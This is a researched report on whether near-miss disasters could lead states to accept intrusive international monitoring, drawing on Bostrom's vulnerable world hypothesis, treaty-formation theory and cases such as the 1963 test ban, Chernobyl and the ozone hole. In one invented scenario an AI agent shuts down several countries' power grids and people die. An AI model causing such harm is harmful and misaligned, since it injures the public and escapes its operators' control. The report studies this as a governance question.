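# Near-miss catastrophes as triggers for international monitoring of dangerous technology

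## What is a near-miss, and what kind of governance is it hoped to bring about?

A near-miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, because of luck or late intervention. The term comes up in arguments about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments rarely let foreigners inspect their laboratories or arsenals, and some people hope a narrow escape would frighten them into accepting international monitoring they had refused before. This hope matters most where one more accident or attack could be catastrophic and no state is strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Many people assume that it would take at least a near-miss to change governments' minds. The 2026 essay *Warning shots* disputes the common belief that governments will do nothing about AI until a system goes rogue and kills people, in an event like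 Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001. One reason it gives is that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and nothing guarantees a smaller one beforehand.

### Near-misses, limited disasters and demonstrations

People lump together at least three sorts of event here, and each leaves different evidence behind.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near-miss. Soviet crews shot down one American aircraft, but no nuclear weapon went off. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), President Kennedy later put the chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The prominent international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability had been very low. The crisis caused hardly any damage, so nobody can settle the disagreement by looking at the damage.

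A limited disaster has victims, as the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo did in 1954. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other also contributed, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned the inhabitants of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. No one could deny that something had gone wrong, though people could still disagree about what it implied for the future.

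A demonstration of capability shows, without hurting anyone, what a technology can do. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues unsuccessfully urged the US government to set off the atomic bomb over an unpopulated area before using it on a city. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same idea for AI. Its open research questions include how to stage controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warnings. The weakness is that a rival may suspect the demonstration was rigged.

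"Warning shot" is the loose name for all of these, and writers disagree about what it means. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build advanced AI, uses the term only for a limited disaster. A commenter on the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that nothing bad happens in a real warning shot, so an event that kills someone is just a shot. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as one that makes more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. Every convincing warning shot succeeds by that definition, so it can't be used to ask whether such events work. It is better to define a warning shot more neutrally, as a limited disaster, near-miss or demonstration that makes a larger future danger plain. Whether governments then act is a separate question, addressed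 by theories of how crises change policy.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Why would anyone want monitoring so intrusive that only a fright could bring it about? Bostrom's paper has the most developed answer.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom puts this down to luck, since people can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means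 anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a loss of more than half of world output lasting over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which Bostrom describes by three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
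2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power and comfort, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

To show how these features could combine into disaster, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but turning it into a weapon took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's version, passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, he would have had to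 tell them why, and some of those he did not tell would have worked it out. If the government had closed the physics departments, idle students would have tried to guess the reason. The materials would also have been easy to get, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

In this "easy nukes" story, many people acting independently could bring down civilisation by each destroying a city. If one person in a million wanted to do this, a world of eight billion would contain eight thousand of them. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, governments could probably find the will to confiscate glass, raid homes and watch everyone continuously. He expects several spectacular warning shots to make a danger of this kind very clear to the public. Without them, he fears the will to take robust preventive action may never appear.

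He considers four ways of making such a world safe. The first is to stop technological development, but that would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He thinks it makes sense to slow particularly dangerous lines of research, mostly to gain time. The second is to change people's motives, which does little good when a few hundred destructive people, or even one, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The other two are preventive policing and global governance, and which of them is needed depends on the danger. Easy nukes would require policing. In a case he names "safe first strike", whichever state attacks first comes through relatively unscathed, so the threat comes from governments and better domestic policing does not help. States would need some authority able to prohibit the weapon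 and inspect for it. A pathogen that one person could release and that would kill billions requires both policing and global governance, because a single state that declined to police its own territory would endanger all the others.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not judge whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance would outweigh their dangers, which include despotism.

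The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, though the heavier weapons need big support teams. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that extreme scenarios that favour more governance have to be weighed against extreme scenarios in which governance itself goes wrong, which people have explored far less.

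In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives an example that helps answer the point about trends. Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the US armed forces, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". Leahy did know explosives, but the physics behind the bomb was only a few decades old, and nothing in his experience pointed to it. Similarly, a chart of weapons up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima, so a flat line today is weak evidence about what remains to be invented. But building the bomb took a state, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one, so the example is stronger evidence for surprises in general than for surprises from small groups. It also doesn't address Hanson's worry about governance.

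The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises some of the people who live under it, so expanded surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's paper partly answers this objection. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many destructive people it would take for a new weapon to cause a catastrophe. If the number is equally likely to fall in any of three to six powers of ten, halving the residual covers only 0.3 of one power, and doubling it would add about as little risk. The radicalising effect would therefore have to be very large to overturn the case for policing, though it could still make life under that policing much worse.

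### Why no state could do it alone

A single powerful state might seem a quicker route to safety than agreement among many. Two conditions close it off.

One is offence dominance, a condition in which attacking is much cheaper or easier than defending. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024) explains why new technologies may favour attackers: a whole society has to adopt a defence, by legal and consensual means, while a single actor can attack as soon as the technology works. For example, a vaccine has to reach hundreds of millions of people, while a pathogen has to be released only once. It is unsettled whether AI favours attackers in every field. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) finds the balance unclear for attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines, and mentions some reasons it might favour defenders, who might get powerful systems early and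 patch their weaknesses first.

The superpowers lived with offence dominance during the Cold War because, by the mid-1960s, each had weapons that could survive a first strike and retaliate, notably missiles on submarines. This kind of deterrence works on governments with something to lose, but not on the apocalyptic residual, even if every one of them were certain to get caught.

The other condition is a small lead, meaning that rivals acquire a capability soon after the first state does. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. Soviet spies shortened that time, but Bostrom thinks the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without them. During its monopoly, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which was not adopted. A small lead also encourages haste. Bostrom describes a leading AI developer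 who must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

A strong state still has options if only one of these conditions holds. With a long lead, it might stop its rivals before they catch up, even if defence would be hard afterwards. With good defences, it could worry less about who catches up. When attack is easy *and* the lead is small, rivals get the weapon before the leader can prevent it, and the leader cannot protect itself afterwards. It also cannot protect itself from small groups on a rival's territory, where its police have no power.

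So the world would lack a hegemon, a state strong enough to create and enforce rules largely by itself. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower imposing a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis, and would be faster than negotiation. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes a strategy for gaining such dominance, in which the United States or an allied coalition races to build advanced AI and so becomes a "hyperpower". But if leads are small and attack is easy, the race produces no such winner. Rivals would then have to reach an agreement, and it is disputed whether they can do so without a dominant power.

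### How far would monitoring have to go?

"Monitoring" can mean anything from a telephone line between two capitals to a camera in a private laboratory. The scale below, which is this report's own and not an established classification, ranks arrangements by how much outsiders can learn about a state's affairs without relying on its government's word. "Intrusive monitoring" means steps 4 to 6.

| Step | What states accept | Example |
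|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks and hotlines | The direct line between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 |
| 2 | Duties to notify | The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident: parties must report accidents whose radioactive release could harm other countries |
| 3 | Declarations and peer review | The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety: parties report on their civil nuclear plants and question one another's reports |
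| 4 | Routine inspection of declared sites | Visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear facilities in states that have renounced nuclear weapons |
| 5 | Inspection of undeclared sites on demand | "Challenge inspections" under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention: a party may request one at any site in another party's territory |
| 6 | Continuous monitoring of laboratories, firms and private persons | No worldwide example; US vetting of staff who handle dangerous pathogens is a partial, national one |

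Steps 4 and 5 could provide much of the control needed over a weapon that only a state can build. Enrichment plants are big, and a government that hides one risks inspectors asking to see the building. A small group building a weapon would not declare its workshop, so routine inspections would not reach it. Inspectors could visit undeclared sites on demand, but somebody would first have to suspect the right one, and a rented room with ordinary equipment gives little cause for suspicion. States would need step 6 to control weapons that small groups could build, along with something like step 5 so that each could check that the others were carrying it out.

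How much of step 6 is needed depends on what the dangerous technique requires. As long as it requires scarce equipment or rare expertise, monitoring laboratories and firms may be enough. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that buyers do not need their own machines. The American vetting rules show the gaps in doing this one country at a time. Someone who fails the check can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules focus on samples of microorganisms, although information is increasingly the greater concern.

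Once the ingredients are common, monitoring has to extend to private individuals. Bostrom's extreme illustration is a deliberately Orwellian "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed, and officers who see something suspicious can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

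AI falls on both sides of this line. Some campaigners, including in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, expect little from warning shots and want an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI. A halt would need monitoring too, because each state would want proof that the others had stopped. The moratorium plans in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* would control large training runs and computing hardware, with verification between states. These targets are large enough for steps 4 and 5 to reach. Models that anyone can download and run are harder to monitor, because a group using one to design a pathogen would leave very little for a visiting inspector to find. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also considers such models impossible to safeguard against misuse.

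## How is a crisis supposed to turn into an international agreement?

For a frightening event to end with foreign inspectors in a laboratory, eight things have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. **Event:** something goes wrong, or nearly does.
2. **Attention:** the public and senior officials notice, in more than one country.
3. **Shared diagnosis:** governments agree on the cause.
4. **Available remedy:** somebody has a workable proposal to hand.
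5. **Bargaining:** states negotiate terms that each of them can live with.
6. **Signature:** governments put their names to a text.
7. **Ratification:** each state approves the text under its own law, often by a vote in parliament.
8. **Enforcement:** states apply the rules at home and check whether the others are doing so.

The steps overlap in practice, and negotiators sometimes go back to an earlier one, but failure at any step can end the process. As an illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one had succeeded, the whole process would succeed about one time in six.

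Suppose an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on computer networks, shuts down the power grids of several neighbouring countries. Engineers take a week to contain it. Some people die, but far fewer than if the power had stayed off for a month.

### From the event to a remedy

A shock helps mainly by drawing attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called the kind of event that does this a "focusing event". It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and policy-makers and the public learn of it at about the same time. The timing matters because people who want to keep a problem quiet usually hear of it first. Birkland studied how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that attention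 was not enough. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and after them Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

The power failure would easily count as a focusing event, but many near-misses would not, because nobody outside government hears of them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the public learned of it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

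Governments can pay attention to a crisis without knowing what caused it. After the power failure, one government might blame the company that built the agent, another the firm that gave it access to the grid controls, and a third a hostile state that had hijacked it. The first explanation leads to rules for AI developers, the second to rules for grid operators, and the third to retaliation. A crisis makes it more urgent to identify the cause but may also make agreement harder, because officials under pressure to name a culprit may pick a convenient one.

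John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why a remedy has to exist before the crisis. In the late 1970s, Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He came to see policy-making as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, statistics, disasters and complaints lead officials to think that something needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists float proposals for years, and the ones that survive look feasible and are acceptable to other specialists. In the political stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood affect what politicians will take up. When the three streams meet, a "policy window" opens, and "policy entrepreneurs", people who have been waiting with a proposal, try to push it through before the window closes. The window may close because officials feel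 they have done something.

Kingdon noticed that policy entrepreneurs attach the same remedy to whatever problem is in the news. Supporters of urban mass transit offered it as a cure for traffic jams, then air pollution, then energy shortages. A crisis therefore tends to promote proposals that already exist, whether or not they fit the problem. After the power failure, these might be faster reporting of cyberattacks and bigger stocks of spare transformers. An inspectorate for AI developers would be a serious option only if someone had already worked out whom to inspect and what to look for.

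Kingdon also doubted that a disaster alone often puts a subject on the agenda. A disaster has more effect when it confirms what people already suspected or follows similar events.

### Why a treaty needs more than a policy window

Kingdon and Birkland both studied the United States, where a majority in Congress can outvote opponents and courts can then make them comply. But a treaty binds only the countries that accept it. The country with the most to lose from a remedy can refuse to join or hold up the talks, and it may well be the country where the crisis began.

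Each government has its own window for action, which depends on its elections, scandals and budget fights. Suppose a treaty needs four governments, and each is receptive in one year out of two, independently of the others. All four would then be receptive together in only one year out of sixteen. A shock that alarms all four at once greatly improves those odds, which is a good reason to expect crises to matter in diplomacy. But a treaty on AI would most need the states whose companies build AI agents, and those may not be the states that the power failure hit.

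Each government also has to bargain at home. In *The Study of International Regimes*, a review of research on regimes (the treaties, bodies and rules through which states jointly govern an issue), Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) highlight the idea of "two-level games", in which bargaining between states is tied to bargaining inside each of them. A minister who offered to let foreign inspectors into AI companies would have to win over the companies, the intelligence services and the opposition, and the other delegations would know this.

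### What a shock does to bargaining

The best-known claim that shocks help states reach agreement comes from Oran Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989). Young argued that states creating a regime usually seek consensus and start without knowing how much they could all gain. Talks can drag on because any state can hold out for better terms, and states that expect a treaty to last have more reason to do so, since they will have to live with the terms for decades. Young hypothesized that an outside shock or crisis makes success more likely by breaking such deadlocks. One of his examples was the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which states agreed on two conventions within months.

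Young offered this as a hypothesis and tested it only preliminarily. His cases concerned natural resources and the environment, and he presumed in a footnote that such regimes do not differ fundamentally from others. Applying his hypothesis to dangerous technology depends heavily on that presumption. States that share a sea or an ozone layer can all benefit if they keep to the rules, but rivals in a military technology may care more about who is ahead, and inspections could reveal their secrets to one another.

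A shock can only break a deadlock if negotiations have already begun. Levy and colleagues note that two decades or more often pass between when an issue reaches the international agenda and when states reach an agreement, as happened with Antarctica. If a shock comes late in that period, draft texts already exist and the negotiators know one another. If the power failure came before anyone had drafted rules for inspecting AI developers, negotiators would have to start near the beginning while memories of it faded. Some shocks also interrupt negotiations. The First World War stopped talks over the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard for six years, and the regime that states created in 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914.

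Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011) traced the international institutions for energy over forty years and found long quiet periods broken by bursts of change. Shocks and dissatisfaction determined when the changes came, but whether states adapted the old arrangements or built new ones depended on how similar the major states' interests were. If this holds for AI, the power failure could bring governments to a conference within weeks but have little influence on whether they agree to a hotline or an inspectorate.

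### Signature, ratification and enforcement

Signing is the other step where a shock clearly helps. Leaders want something to show an alarmed public, and a summit gives them a deadline. This pressure favours terms that everyone can accept in time, so a duty to notify neighbours about dangerous incidents would probably win agreement more easily than a right to search company premises.

Ratification comes months or years later. By then the fear has faded and the companies have had time to work out what inspections would cost them. A second shock at this stage can work against a treaty. The United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have prolonged the regime for the northern fur seal. According to Young, many people attribute the refusal to a sharp fall in the seal population and the belief of many animal rights advocates that the regime could not deal with it. In an earlier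 article, Young (1982) listed outside forces, internal contradictions and shifts in power among the pressures that change existing regimes.

How hard a treaty is to enforce depends on the kind of problem it addresses. Levy and colleagues distinguish coordination problems from collaboration problems. In a coordination problem, states mainly need to settle on the same rule, and nobody gains much by breaking it afterwards. A common format for warning neighbours about an attack on the grid comes close to this. In a collaboration problem, each state would like the others to obey while it cheats. Limits on a militarily useful technology are a collaboration problem, so they need monitoring. Fear is least useful at that step, because the temptation to cheat would outlast memories of the power failure. States also have to make private actors comply, as they do with fishers and the owners of oil tankers.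 Levy and colleagues call a regime a "dead letter" when it has written rules but governments do not expect one another to follow them.

A weak first agreement isn't necessarily a failure, though. The same review reports that the first rules on the ozone layer and on pollution in the Mediterranean and the Baltic were grossly inadequate, and that states strengthened them as they learned more. The power failure might likewise lead to a modest treaty on reporting incidents, with inspectors added later. But the polluters had less reason to hide their activities than weapon developers would.

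### Five conditions, and how far to trust them

A survey of past crises, written for people who work on AI governance, compares the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic, and briefly discusses earlier epidemics. It uses these cases to identify five conditions that make an agreement more likely if they are in place when a crisis comes.

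| Condition | Step it mainly helps | In the invented power failure |
|---|---|---|
| An existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to call rivals together | Bargaining | Weak: no international body inspects AI developers |
| Clear attribution | Shared diagnosis | Doubtful: governments suspect the developer, the grid operator and a hostile state |
| Harm across borders | Attention | Met, though perhaps not in the states that matter most |
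| Aligned political interests | Bargaining and ratification | Unknown |
| Ready solutions | Available remedy | Met for incident reports, not for inspections |

None of the five is directly about enforcement. The survey covers when crises lead to agreements of any kind, so a treaty that only requires a telephone call counts as a success. It gives little idea of what would make states accept intrusive monitoring.

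The survey selects cases that are well documented, clearly bounded, often cited in debates about AI, and different in how much cooperation followed. Including Three Mile Island, which produced no treaty, was sensible, because a survey of successes alone could not show what sets them apart. But five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the four main cases cover at most four of these. If several conditions are present in one case, nobody can tell which of them mattered. The conditions also affect one another, because a trusted institution makes it easier to establish a cause and a cheap remedy helps to align interests. Once states have signed, it is also easy to conclude that their interests must have been aligned. The survey calls its findings a rough map and not a predictive model.

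The cases people often cite are also a skewed sample, because crises that led to something are easier to remember. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, argues that major change in the institutions of world order requires crisis. Its examples include the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Such examples can show that a crisis often came before an institution, but not how often a crisis leads to one, because they leave out the crises that led nowhere. Chesterman does add that states react inconsistently and have struggled to act on climate change despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Crisis is not always necessary either, since states agreed treaties on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967 without a disaster in either place.

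Studying failures as well as successes partly corrects this problem. *Cooperation in the Face of Transboundary Crisis*, by Blondin, Boin and Ekengren, starts from the observation that even European Union members do not always cooperate when a crisis crosses their borders, despite having more common institutions than any other group of states. *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis by Rowlands, compares ozone depletion with global warming. By the end of 1991 states had a regime for ozone but not for warming. The thesis proposes three necessary conditions for a regime: scientific consensus, costs that each state can tolerate at home, and terms that are fair between rich and poor countries. Public opinion can speed up agreement but is not necessary. If that is right, a frightened public could speed up a treaty that governments could already afford, but could not make up for intolerable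 costs.

Two cases are too few to establish this, and Levy and colleagues expect the search for necessary conditions to be "frustrating and relatively fruitless", since states reach agreement by several different routes. They would prefer a database of many regimes, but that would still leave out near-misses that produced no regime. A fairer test would list shocks without regard to what followed, then count how many led to agreements. Even that list would omit near-misses that governments have kept secret.

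## Which crises produced new international regimes, and what did those regimes demand?

Governments made new international rules after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. Only the missile crisis was a near-miss in the strict sense. Chernobyl, SARS and the 2001 attacks killed people, and the ozone hole was a sign of damage that had built up unnoticed for years. The times below run from the end of the missile crisis or, for the other events, from when they became widely known, to the day states signed or adopted a text.

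### The missile crisis and the quarrel over inspections

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba. Messages between Moscow and Washington had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final reply read out on the radio to save time. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats signed an agreement to connect the two capitals by teleprinter. The United States had already proposed fast links between heads of government before the crisis, in its disarmament plan of April 1962. This hotline is step 1 on the intrusiveness scale, since each government learns only what the other chooses to send.

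The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed on 5 August 1963, a little over nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Negotiators had wanted a complete ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many foreign inspections to allow each year.

The test-ban talks were already several years old. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. According to CNA's 2023 study *Working with the Adversary*, many hurried tests followed before the moratorium took hold seven months later. It lasted nearly three years with no treaty or agreed way to check compliance, and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

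A treaty needed a way to detect cheating. Other countries can detect a bomb exploded in the air by collecting its radioactive debris, but a bomb exploded underground produces a tremor, which the instruments of the time could not always distinguish from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two sides haggled over the number of visits. The figures below come from a chronology in Time magazine and from the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which condenses the official documents on arms control under Kennedy.

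| Date | Inspections a year sought by the United States | Inspections a year offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped, along with the underground ban | None |

A few visits more or less mattered, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. They would have an 81 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site with seven visits, and about 50 per cent with three. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would drop to 14 and 6 per cent. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but the Americans still had reason to want more visits. Khrushchev had reason to want fewer, because a visit to the site of a real earthquake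 would expose the surrounding area as much as a visit to a test site. He maintained that more than three visits would amount to spying. This is an early case of the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets.

Technology was narrowing the gap. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven visits, the United States had tacitly admitted that better detection made most visits unnecessary. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists had endorsed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors without an inspector present. Khrushchev liked the idea, but Kennedy replied that his scientists would need far more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, and Kennedy's science adviser told him the boxes would not remove the need for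 visits.

The two sides came closest just after the missile crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would give up his outright opposition to inspections. He seems to have believed that he was accepting an American offer. The US negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side thought Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas with few earthquakes, and his aide supported his account. In March 1963 the United States expressed regret for any misunderstanding but refused the lower number.

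When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev announced that he would allow no inspections. The negotiators turned at once to a test ban without them. The United States and Britain had drafted one in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet side objected to two clauses, one allowing peaceful explosions and the other allowing a country to withdraw. Within two days the Americans had given up the first to keep the second. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three countries signed the treaty 21 days after the talks opened. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, attributes this speed to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

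The Cuban missile crisis probably helped to make the limited test ban treaty acceptable. At the end of it, Kennedy and Khrushchev each wrote of the need for progress on arms control, and Khrushchev's December letter reversed his refusal of 1961. He then accepted a limited ban in 1963, although he had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in September 1961. But the Soviet Union had also completed two large series of tests, and its quarrel with China had become public by the time of the Moscow talks, which gave Khrushchev another reason to seek better relations with the West. The crisis did not produce agreement on inspections, even though by February 1963 the two sides were only four or five visits a year apart.

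The treaty set up no inspectorate and required no declarations. Each country watched for violations with its own instruments, so the treaty doesn't reach step 1 on the scale. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963. By then the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were preparing higher-yield underground tests.

### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected high radiation two days later. Fallout had reached other European countries without warning, so the obvious remedy was a duty to warn. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led by Hans Blix, took charge of drafting one. Its governing board decided on 21 May to convene experts, who met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. According to the IAEA's *Measures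 to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states agreed by consensus on two draft conventions. Governments adopted both at a special session of the agency's general conference and began signing them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The experts could draw on earlier work, which is described in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In the mid-1960s, IAEA members worked on a draft agreement about emergency assistance but abandoned it. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked for a convention. Governments saw the benefits of a binding agreement but thought negotiating one would take too long, so the IAEA issued advisory guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in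 1985. Several European neighbours also had agreements with one another. Chernobyl persuaded governments to replace the advisory guidelines with binding rules.

Neither convention requires much of a state. Under the Early Notification Convention, a state must promptly report the time, place and nature of an accident, along with other data that neighbours need to protect themselves. This duty applies only when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and has crossed or may cross a border with consequences for safety in another country. The convention therefore excludes most near-misses, such as a near-meltdown with no likely release, even though these events could teach states how to avoid the next accident. *Cherobyl* [sic], a law-journal note, recommended amending the convention to cover lesser incidents too.

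Accidents with nuclear weapons are also exempt. After many governments objected, the five nuclear-weapon states of the time pledged to report such accidents voluntarily if a neighbour was likely to suffer (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Under the companion agreement, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state asked for help decides for itself whether it can give any, and on what terms (IAEA). Both conventions belong at step 2.

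The Option Space, whose survey of crises is the source of the five conditions above, argues that agreement would have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member but might have stayed away from a conference called by Western states, and the agency had both engineers and lawyers on its staff. This is plausible, though the conventions were also short and easy to obey. Each could enter into force once three states had consented to be bound, so no single government could hold them up. The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after governments began signing it.

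Rules on how safely a country runs its reactors took much longer. Experts had been suggesting a safety treaty since the 1960s, and by 1986 the IAEA had five safety codes and 55 guides, all voluntary. In 1990 members of the European Community proposed a conference, which met in 1991 and led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Representatives of 84 countries adopted it in June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. Some governments had wanted it to cover all nuclear installations and waste, but after long argument the final text covered only civil power plants on land.

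States that join the convention must send the other parties a report on their plants every three years and answer questions about it at a review meeting. There is no penalty for falling short. The drafters called it an "incentive convention", meaning that it relies on the parties' common interest in safety and the prospect of explaining themselves to their peers. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. Three IAEA lawyers writing in the 2006 collection think the reviews have led to real improvements, and more countries now publish their reports. But the parties at the 2005 meeting concluded that all of those attending were complying, so the review can't do much to identify which countries are running dangerous plants.

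The companies that run the plants went somewhat further. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. According to WANO's own history, the accident ended the illusion that operators could work only within their own companies or countries. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* traces many of its programmes to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American companies had set up after Three Mile Island. Members send experts to review one another's plants, aiming to cover every reactor at least once every six years. The reviewers go inside the plants, which the 1994 convention does not require, but they are industry colleagues rather than officials, and WANO has no regulatory power. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* explains that the American institute has tighter sanctions because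 it works within a single country's laws. WANO also belongs at step 3.

In 1988, two years after Chernobyl, governments finished linking two treaties on compensation for nuclear damage, but revising how much money victims could claim took until 2004. The treaties, one mostly European and the other open to all countries, had coexisted without a link since the early 1960s. Experts had done much of the work on a link from 1972 to 1975, and the IAEA had taken it up again before the accident. Much less groundwork existed for revising the amounts. Chernobyl did not change the inspections meant to stop countries diverting nuclear material into weapons. The accident exposed a failure to warn and a badly designed reactor, and governments addressed only those problems.

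### The ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that damages living cells. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that destroys it. In May 1985 British scientists published measurements showing that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

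A lot of preparation came before the British paper. The contents of *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the negotiations, list an international plan of action in 1977, a negotiating group in 1981, a first draft treaty in 1982 and a proposal to control CFCs in 1983. In March 1985, two months before the paper appeared, governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that required no cuts. Although they did not yet know of the hole, they also asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to keep working on a CFC protocol and to call a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible.

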